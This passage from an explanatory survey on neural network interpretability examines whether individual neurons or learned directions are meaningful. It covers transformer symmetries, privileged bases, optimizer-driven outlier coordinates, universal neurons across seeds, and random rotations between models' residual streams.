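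*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* proves that the only other symmetry of standard attention layers is reordering the heads. In a transformer with 110 million weights, these symmetries make over 1.1 million dimensions redundant, or about 1% of the total.

Position codes can reduce this freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* shows that older sinusoidal codes preserve it, but many newer models use rotary codes (RoPE), which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. **S** must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after those rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the query-key freedom from 128² = 16,384 dimensions to 128. The values keep their full freedom because RoPE doesn't act on them.

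Engineers already use the difference between these parts. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the values inside attention heads to make language models easier to store at low precision. It doesn't rotate the queries and keys, because RoPE allows too few rotations to help. The weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function comes between the weight matrices.

### Rotating the residual stream

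Rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that read or write it, also leaves the outputs unchanged if the whole model shares one rotation. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) explains that the rotation must be shared because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and both must use the same axes.

Normalization layers further restrict which rotations preserve the network's function. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Rotations don't affect a vector's length, but they usually change the average of its coordinates, so only those that leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) in place are guaranteed to preserve the function. LayerNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which one must fold into the next layer's weights before rotating. The restriction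 is small in a large model. GPT-2's stream has 768 dimensions, and the number of independent rotations falls from 294,528 to 293,761.

A small example network has a two-dimensional stream and an MLP layer with two ReLU neurons, with no biases or normalization. The rotation turns (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b).

| Quantity | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the MLP layer | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
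| Weights with which neuron 1 reads the stream | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Weights with which neuron 2 reads the stream | (1, −1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |
| Weighted sums | 4 and −1 | 4 and −1 |
| Neuron activations after ReLU | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Weights with which neuron 1 writes to the stream | (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| Stream after the MLP layer | (1, 4) | (3.8, 1.6) |
| Weights with which the output reads the stream | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
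| Output | 5 | 5 |

Every coordinate of the stream has changed, but the neurons' activations are the same. The direction that neuron 1 reads was (2, 1) and is now (2, −1), because it has rotated along with the stream, and its value on this input is still 4. (With LayerNorm, this particular example would fail, since no rotation of a plane leaves (1, 1) in place except a full turn.)

Rotation also preserves angles. The two neurons' reading directions have the same lengths in both models, and their dot product is 1 in both. So features that are perpendicular in a transformer's residual stream stay perpendicular in every rotated version. This isn't guaranteed for equivalent versions of the album network, or inside a head's values, where **S** doesn't have to be a rotation.

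### Coordinates, neurons and directions

Exact equivalence therefore strongly supports Shalizi's argument as applied to the coordinates of the residual stream and of the queries, keys and values. If coordinate 212 of the stream tracks cities, an equivalent model exists in which no coordinate does, even if the optimizer favours some coordinates in practice.

The existence of equivalent networks is a much weaker reason to doubt that neurons count as representations than to doubt that learned directions do. Any equivalent tanh network must have every unit in the minimal network, and an equivalent ReLU network can omit one only if it has special weights or a different layout. In a transformer, rotating the residual stream leaves the MLP neurons unchanged.

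Whether a claim about a direction applies to other versions of the model depends on how researchers specify the direction. The coordinates (2, 1) identify it in only one version. "The direction that neuron 1 reads" identifies the corresponding direction in every rotated version, and its value for any given input is the same in all of them. Claims that specify directions in this second way hold in every rotated version, and researchers can state most claims about directions that the model uses this way.

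The theorems about neurons are less reassuring than they look, though, because exact equivalence can depend on tiny details. Clipped ReLU, c(t), which is ReLU capped at 1, satisfies c(t) = ½c(2t) + ½c(2t − 1), so a network could replace one unit for Anna's face with two, one for weak evidence and one for strong. Yet Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) construct functions arbitrarily close to clipped ReLU for which, duplicates aside, swapping units is the only symmetry. It's hard to believe that whether a unit represents a face depends on a difference too small to noticeably affect any output.

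The theorems also require networks to agree on every possible input. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that if networks need to agree on just a finite set of examples, the variety of networks that qualify can only grow. For a single input, Zhao and colleagues show that even a nonlinear network can compensate for any invertible change to its incoming weights, as long as the hidden activations aren't all zero. So the case against neurons has to rely on retrained networks, which usually perform equally well but don't compute exactly the same function. The theorems don't determine whether those networks share their units, so experiments are needed to find out.

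## Why some layers favour the neuron basis

In a linear network, chance alone would almost never produce a single unit that represents Nonna Anna. Yet in some layers of real networks, researchers find neurons that each track one feature fairly cleanly. The usual explanation is that these layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the training procedure treats the neurons' axes differently from rotated ones. If so, chance may determine which neuron tracks a feature, but chance alone doesn't explain why single neurons track features.

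### Two sources of privilege

A layer's architecture favours certain axes if rotating a vector before applying the nonlinear function σ can give a different result from rotating it afterwards, that is, if σ(**Qz**) ≠ **Q**σ(**z**) for some rotation **Q** and vector **z**. This is true of ReLU, which sets negative coordinates to zero, because a rotation can change which coordinates are negative.

A similar test applies to the optimizer, the rule that uses the gradient (how quickly the loss rises with each weight) to change the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a fixed number η and subtracts the result from the weights. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that SGD has no favoured axes. If a matrix **R** rotates the weights **w**, it also rotates the gradient **g**, so the new weights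 are **Rw** − η**Rg** = **R**(**w** − η**g**), which is **R** applied to the weights SGD would have produced without the rotation.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this estimate equals the size of the current gradient, so every weight moves the same distance. If two weights have the gradient (3, 4), SGD moves them along (3, 4), while Adam moves them along (1, 1). Rotating the axes so that (a, b) becomes (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b) turns the gradient into (5, 0). Both optimizers then move along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) on the old axes, so the rotation changes Adam's direction but not SGD's.

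A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but it does not guarantee that they will, since superposition has the opposite effect. Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

### Random directions in vision networks

For some years it was unclear whether neurons were more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a network trained on handwritten digits and collected the test images that most activated individual units, then those that most activated random weighted combinations of units. Both sets of images looked coherent. For example, one unit favoured digits with a rounded lower stroke, and one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. They saw the same pattern in AlexNet, a network that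 classifies photographs, and suggested that "it is the space, rather than the individual units" that contains the meaning.

But Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at those that produced the strongest responses. A direction's top images may have something in common even if the images that produce weaker responses do not.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgment with a count of the units that detect labelled concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled images in which people had marked the locations of 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures and objects. For each unit, they compared the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the places people had labelled as, say, lamps. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This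 threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area, but Bau and colleagues found that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds. Human raters accepted the automatic labels for 71% of the interpretable units in the layer most relevant here, compared with 91% for labels that people had written.

That layer was the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, with 256 units. Bau and colleagues rotated its activations at random and scored the 256 new axes the same way. The new axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

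The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could rotate the activations back. It described the same activations on new axes without changing the network's features, and the description got worse. This is direct evidence, at least for this layer, that something in the trained network favours reading it unit by unit, contrary to Shalizi's strong conclusion. The test only counts concepts on the list, though, so it would miss a rotated axis that tracked something nobody had labelled.

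### Rotating before the nonlinear function

Brown and colleagues asked whether the rest of a network could adapt if a layer's features pointed in other directions. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's weighted sums, just before the nonlinear function, then froze that layer and retrained all the later layers on the same data. Next they rotated and froze the second layer, and so on through the network.

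Even after retraining, the error was substantially higher, and it rose more as the rotations reached deeper layers. Brown and colleagues found that rotating the trained layers raised the error about as much as leaving those layers at their random starting weights. Rotating only one layer at a time also raised the error. Rotation did less harm in the first few layers, but networks can often work with random features there anyway.

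This shows that most bases are bad for these features, because random rotations sample from all possible bases. It doesn't show that only one basis is good, because random rotations would almost certainly miss other good bases if they are rare. Brown and colleagues conclude that the basis matters but isn't unique, since networks trained from different seeds perform equally well even though their neurons match poorly.

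The result also doesn't show that the rotated axes are bad in themselves. The frozen layer had learned weights suited to the original axes, and a network trained from the start with the new axes might have found other features that suited them. Still, the result narrows premise 1 considerably. In a linear network, every rotation of a good layer gives another good network, but here almost none does, even when the later layers can adapt. Adam can't be the reason, because Brown and colleagues trained this network with SGD.

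A more direct way to test the nonlinear function is to rotate its axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), George Bird built an activation function whose special directions can point anywhere. One version measures how far the activation vector extends along each chosen direction, replaces negative values with zero and compresses the rest with tanh. It then adds up the directions, each scaled by its resulting value. If the chosen directions are the neurons' axes, this resembles an ordinary activation function. Choosing other directions separates the function's special directions from the neurons' axes.

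Bird found that activations tend to line up with the directions the activation function singles out, and that the alignment moves when those directions move. So the activation function causes the alignment, and features line up with neurons only because designers normally apply the function to one neuron at a time. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) adds that normalization, starting weights and optimizers can also single out directions.

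### A cost that favours aligned neurons

Limits on activity can also cause features to align with neurons. Suppose two neurons must represent whether Anna is in a picture and whether it was taken outdoors. Their activations can't be negative, and training penalizes the sum of their squares. All four combinations of Anna and outdoors are equally common.

If each neuron tracks one feature, the squared activations for the four feature combinations sum to 0, 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives one neuron the sum of the features and the other their difference, both divided by √2. The second neuron's value can be as low as −0.71, so it needs a constant of 0.71 added to keep it from going negative. The next layer can subtract the constant, but the average sum of squared activations rises to 1.5.

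The advantage depends on which combinations of features occur. If every picture of Anna was taken outdoors, the outdoors value minus the Anna value would never be negative, so the rotated code would need no constant. Rotation preserves the sum of squares, so neither code would then have an advantage. This pressure can therefore separate features that vary freely, but it may leave features mixed together if they depend on each other.

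### Special coordinates in the residual stream

The architecture gives little reason for the residual stream's coordinates to be special. But Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic looked for such coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters and found that, in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude somewhere in a test batch. Features pointing in random directions would spread out over all the coordinates.

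Kurtosis measures this without a threshold, because it is high when a few extreme values dominate. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. If 99 coordinates are split between 1 and −1 and the other is 20, the kurtosis is over 60. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

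The Anthropic team then tested possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** When they replaced standard LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike, the extreme values remained and perhaps even grew.
- **Rounding errors.** Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. The researchers trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. Special coordinates were therefore not needed for good performance.

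When all layers of these rotated models shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared on the axes that the layers used for their computations. When each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation, the effect nearly vanished. The effect therefore seems to build up because many layers work on the same axes. Of the remaining explanations, the team mainly suspected the Adam optimizer, but they did not claim to have proven this.

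Researchers later strengthened the case by training the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison is hard to repeat on a large model.

### Why the optimizer isn't the whole story

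He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, give an equation that helps explain what a change of axes does to these extreme values. They use a kurtosis *K* of the coordinates' typical sizes, which is 1 if all are equal. For *n* inputs and *d* coordinates, with activations scaled so that their average square is 1,

*n*²*dK* + *C* = *S*.

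*C* measures how strongly different coordinates vary together, by adding up their squared products. *S* adds up the squared dot products between inputs. Rotating the activations doesn't change *S*, so if a rotation raises *K*, it must lower *C*. For one input with activations (√2, 0), *K* is 2 and *C* is 0, so *S* is 1·2·2 + 0 = 4. Rotating by 45 degrees gives activations of (1, 1), so *K* is 1, *C* is 2, and *S* is 1·2·1 + 2 = 4. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that optimizers like Adam are bad at increasing *C*, so *K* grows instead.

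He and colleagues also tested this with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam on axes rotated to suit the gradients. In transformers with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, and the models predicted text slightly better. But removing the normalization layers greatly reduced the extreme values even with Adam. Anthropic's experiment had only swapped one kind of normalization for another, so it ruled out LayerNorm's own bias toward certain axes as the cause, but not a contribution from normalization in general. He and colleagues suspect an interaction between normalization and Adam. Removing the standard normalization layers and using SOAP together lowered the kurtosis to 1.2.

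Results with Muon, a newer optimizer, also point to several causes. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Adam rescales each weight separately, while Muon works on whole matrices. Any gradient matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, and each pair has a strength. Muon makes these strengths roughly equal. The directions come from the gradient itself, so rotating the gradient also rotates the update. Muon is no longer just experimental, since a variant of it was used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

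In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two optimizers in models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They also tried replacing the normalization layers' separate scale for each coordinate with a single scale, and adding learned matrices that spread out large values from the token embeddings.

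| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for all weights | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both changes | 0.04 |

Muon alone did little if Adam still trained the embeddings, and the kurtosis stayed high even when Muon was used throughout. Either of the other changes helped, but the extreme values disappeared only with both. Engineers may also bring back some preference for neurons. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) describes newer versions of Muon, such as NorMuon, that rebalance updates between neurons.

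Adam also appears to train some networks faster on the standard axes than on random ones. Maes and colleagues rotated each gradient, let Adam compute its step on the new axes, and rotated the step back. Randomly rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a small GPT-2 model and 96% for a vision transformer, but barely affected a ResNet. Rotating each neuron's incoming weights separately did no harm, and rotations chosen to suit the gradients made GPT-2 train faster than on the standard axes. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) suggest that Adam's performance on a given set of axes may depend mainly on how close its updates are to being orthogonal.

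This is only indirect evidence about representations. Rotating all the weights together mixes weights from different layers, which no rotation of a layer's activations would do. A coordinate can also have very large values, and therefore high kurtosis, without tracking anything that people would recognize. The experiments do show that the special coordinates result largely from engineering choices. They are contingent, since other choices remove them, but they aren't a matter of luck like the effects of a random seed.

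A direction in the stream can also matter for reasons unrelated to its coordinates. Guda calls the geometry around the direction that the output layer reads for the next predicted token privileged. Scrambling the directions that varied most between prompts, after removing this one, changed the model's text at the first or second token on average. Scrambling a random set of directions had no effect until about the 23rd token. The direction that the output layer reads changes with each prediction, so it isn't a basis, and it would rotate along with the stream.

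### How far features align in language models

Many features don't align with a transformer's MLP neurons, even though those neurons form a privileged basis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared the features a sparse autoencoder learned from Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream with the neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons were much harder to interpret than the features and typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

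Neurons look better when researchers ask which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activations. With the better of two ranking methods, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. A sparse autoencoder needed about as many entries to do the same.

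Arora and colleagues also compared the neurons with the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, which are weighted sums of the same neurons after the nonlinear function. Explaining the behaviour took about 100 times as many output coordinates as neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates don't. The result fits that hypothesis, but the comparison isn't as clean as the rotation by Bau and colleagues, because the output map also reduces the neurons' activity to fewer dimensions.

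In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, found neurons that were repeatedly influential together, and tested these groups on new prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing this group changed the model's top choice to complete "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

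They measured such changes with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Across prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they removed all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping these six and four that influence many kinds of prompt, the median was 0.053. Removing any one of the six does almost nothing because they mostly act as backups for one another, so the useful unit here is a small group of ordinary neurons.

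Thousands of groups passed these tests, including groups for addition, closing brackets and copying names from earlier in the text. But together they explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. On the remaining prompts, the computation may be spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

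## Whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons and directions

The six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B follow "an" with a vowel come from one training run. A run with another seed might have produced six similar neurons, or a model that handles "an" in some other way. Premise 2 implies that such differences are due to luck. Researchers test this by training the same design with different seeds and comparing what the networks' neurons and directions respond to. If a feature gets its own neuron in every run, the seed can't be the reason. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gave this kind of agreement its name.

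### How to match neurons

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so researchers have to search for matching pairs across networks. They usually run two networks on the same inputs and calculate the correlation between each neuron in one and each neuron in the other. Correlation ignores the scale of a neuron's activity, which is useful because a ReLU network can compute the same function with that scale changed.

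Suppose network A has two neurons for faces, A1 and A2, and one for grass, A3. Network B has a single neuron for faces, B2, and one for grass, B1. The correlations might be:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If we pair each neuron in A with its best match, both face neurons are paired with B2, and the average correlation is 0.8. If every neuron must have a different partner, the best arrangement pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, and the average falls to 0.57. A2 then appears to have no counterpart, even though network B also tracks faces. Reordering network B's neurons to line up with their partners is called permutation matching. *Model Merging* (2026) describes an alternative that uses no data and finds the order that makes the two networks' weights most similar.

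Many studies count two neurons as matched if their correlation is above 0.5. This threshold is lenient, since at 0.5 one neuron's activity accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. In the album network, if Anna's presence and being outdoors are independent and equally common, a unit that tracks Anna has a correlation of 0.71 with a unit that responds equally to both, so the two would count as matched.

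### Early results from vision networks

Li and colleagues trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies were all between 58.6% and 58.9%. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts in another network. Others had none, and these became more common in the later convolutional layers:

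| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The choice of correlation doesn't seem to explain this. Li and colleagues got much the same results when they used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of several neurons in the other network, with a penalty that favoured using only a few. This worked well in the first two layers, taking an average of 4.7 neurons in the first and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons cover the same subspace in different networks, but the axes within each subspace vary. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

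The fifth-layer result is surprising because Bau and colleagues found that units in that layer of a similar network were much easier to label than rotated axes. A layer's features can therefore tend to align with individual neurons even if the features that do so differ between training runs.

When Brown and colleagues widened a small image classifier up to 32 times, the average correlation between matched neurons in separately trained networks stayed almost flat. Wider networks might be expected to agree more, because the randomness of the starting weights averages out as a layer grows. Earlier studies seemed to support this. After reordering one wide network's neurons to match another's, researchers could average the two networks' weights and get a network that still worked well, which suggested that the two were nearly the same network in a different order. In Brown and colleagues' experiment,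 averaging also did less and less damage as the networks widened, despite the flat correlation.

Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wider networks when they didn't reorder the neurons, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate averaging because they are robust to noise. Except at the narrowest widths, matched neurons were less correlated between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

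They also trained one network, copied its first two blocks of layers into a second network, froze them there, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. The later neurons of the two networks then matched much better. Much of the mismatch between later layers may therefore arise because they build on early layers that settled on different axes.

### Universal neurons in language models

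An average over all neurons can hide a minority that match well. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such a minority in five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and found each neuron's best match in each of the other models.

With almost 100,000 candidates, some good matches will occur by chance. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after scrambling each layer's neurons with a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation was more than 0.5 higher with the real neurons than with the scrambled ones. Only 1,253 of one model's 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

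Most of these neurons had clear interpretations. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, to a token's position in the text, or to places in Japan. Some were easier to understand by their effects, such as one that made the model less likely to predict a year. Universal neurons were typically inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron with a single meaning. The distribution of inputs to the other neurons looked more like a bell curve.

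For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only about 0.1 on average. This suggests that some features reliably get their own neuron, at least when the design and data stay the same. If chance decided which features got one, we would expect many neurons to have a good match in some runs and a poor one in others.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions much more than setting all the other neurons to zero. The effect was largest in the first layer, so it may be better evidence about early processing than about neurons for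 abstract concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues found a larger share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small (4.16%) than in GPT-2 medium (1.23%), and left open whether such neurons become rarer as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues later studied this question in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, 2026). They compared models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, so the models differed in more than their random seeds. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match, with no minimum correlation.

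The number of shared neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features share a limited total of "cleanness", where a feature's neuron is cleaner the less it responds to anything else. They assume that the *r*-th most important feature has importance proportional to *r*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Making a feature's neuron cleaner brings diminishing returns, and the total cleanness available grows in proportion to the number of neurons, *N*. When *N* increases, the best allocation uses some of the added cleanness to make the most important features even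 cleaner, and only the rest for new features. The number of features clean enough to match across models therefore grows as *N*^(1/β), which is slower than *N*.

The measured exponents fit this model if β is between about 1.4 and 2, but the model doesn't fix β in advance. A better test is the model's prediction that shared neurons should become more selective in larger networks while the rest remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern in both language and vision models, though they had to use indirect measures of selectivity.

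Shared neurons can be very selective. Dravid and colleagues used the activity of one shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B, which responded to JavaScript, as the only signal for picking JavaScript functions out of code in several languages. It scored 0.98, where 1 means finding every JavaScript function and nothing else. Another neuron in the model that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in OPT scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06.

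### Axes shared by networks and brains

Systems that differ by much more than a random seed also share axes. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compares the axes in several brain systems with those in networks trained on natural images or sounds. It reports that the axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks. These axes also had practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring. Consistency here means that the axes agree more than arbitrary ones would, so most individual neurons could still have no close match.

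In the follow-up *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. The ones that matched were more accurate, whichever layer was involved, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. But the measure of alignment also reflects how similar the two layers are as a whole, so the networks trained to match may have benefited from copying a successful network's representations in general, not only its axes.

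In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect different networks to share axes. They prove that if an invertible linear map (plus a constant shift) relates two networks' weighted sums in each of two adjacent layers, the neurons in the earlier layer must match one by one, except for neurons whose nonlinearity the task doesn't use.

The proof for ReLU networks relies on creases, the places where a neuron's output abruptly changes slope. If two neurons in network A have the weighted sums z₁ and z₂, their creases are where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0. If the corresponding sums in network B are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, its creases are where z₁ = −z₂ and where z₁ = z₂. The two networks match linearly before the ReLU, but they can't match linearly in the next layer because no linear map can move a crease.

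The theorem also gives a minimum amount of agreement. If a layer has 100 neurons and no network of that design can do the task using fewer than 80 of them, at least 80% of the neurons must match. Harder tasks require more neurons, so they also require more agreement. A second theorem shows that if two networks with no spare neurons solve a sufficiently hard task and match linearly in the last layer, they must match in all the earlier layers too.

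Trained networks almost never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of their theorems. The low match rates that Li and colleagues found don't contradict the theorems. Linear predictions between their networks were poor in the later layers, where the fewest neurons matched, so the theorems' main condition didn't hold there.

### A random rotation between residual streams

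Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream isn't enough to align two models, because an equivalent model can have its stream rotated in any way. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) measured the differences between nine Pythia-70m models, which have 512-dimensional streams and were trained with different seeds.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's stream, used it to reconstruct the other models' activations, and measured the explained variance. This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation, and negative for anything worse. It ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 at different points in the stream and was negative from the output of the third layer onwards.

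McCann then ran the same text through two models at a time and found the rotation that brought one model's activations closest to the other's. Rotating the activations before applying the autoencoder raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The fitted rotations look random. One check is how far a rotation **R** is from the identity **I**, which leaves every coordinate in place. The squared distance is the sum of the squared entries of **R** − **I**, which equals 2*d* minus twice the sum of **R**'s diagonal entries, where *d* is the number of dimensions, here 512. For a random rotation in many dimensions, the diagonal sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2 · 512) = 32.00. The average across pairs of models and points in the stream was 31.99. The rotation angles also followed the distribution expected for random rotations.

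This strongly supports premise 2 for the coordinates of the stream. If coordinate 212 tracks cities in one model, that gives almost no reason to expect coordinate 212 to track them in another. The coordinates also aren't stable within a single training run. An autoencoder failed to transfer between an early checkpoint and the final one of the same Pythia model, but a rotation raised its explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73.

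McCann goes further and concludes that the models learn the same features up to a rotation. The evidence for this is weaker, for several reasons:

- **Good reconstruction doesn't require shared features.** McCann ran a similar experiment on a tiny transformer trained to check nested brackets. There, the autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations, nearly as much as it explained in other models after rotation. So a high score may show only that the streams have similar overall statistics.
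- **Individual dictionary entries agree only moderately.** In the Pythia models, the correlation between an entry's activity on one model and on another averaged between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation, depending on the point in the stream, and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards.
- **One result conflicts with a random rotation.** McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model, and their decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. But after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among 4,096 directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random directions and barely moved during training.
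- **The networks aren't rotated copies of one another.** In the bracket-checking models, no rotation brought the weights close to matching, and removing corresponding components had noticeably different effects.

McCann also built steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia model and added them to the others. They changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann expects the vectors to transfer properly if they are rotated first, but didn't test this. All of these models are also very small, and McCann says the main remaining test is to try models with at least 10 billion parameters.

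A random rotation between models can be consistent with the finding that a few coordinates of the residual stream are special. That finding compares coordinates within one model, while McCann's tests whether the same coordinates do the same thing in different models. Each seed could have special coordinates in different places. A test of the whole rotation can also easily miss a few shared coordinates. Even if two coordinates did exactly the same thing in both models, the expected distance from the identity would only fall from 32.00 to √(2 · 510) = 31.94, which is within the normal range of McCann's results.

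### What makes networks vary less

How much networks differ between runs also depends on what they have to learn and how they learn it. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 small recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering a value over a delay or keeping track of a position from a series of movements. They trained 50 networks at a time to the same level of performance and compared them in three ways:

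- **Dynamics:** how similarly the hidden activity evolves over time.
- **Weights:** how similar the connections are after permutation matching.
- **Behaviour:** how similarly the networks respond to sequences twice as long as those in training.

They then changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
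| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Wider network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalties that favour simpler connections | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning here means a network changes its hidden activity to suit the task instead of relying on the random features it started with. Huang and Rajan suggest that this makes weights vary more between networks because each network moves further from its starting weights.

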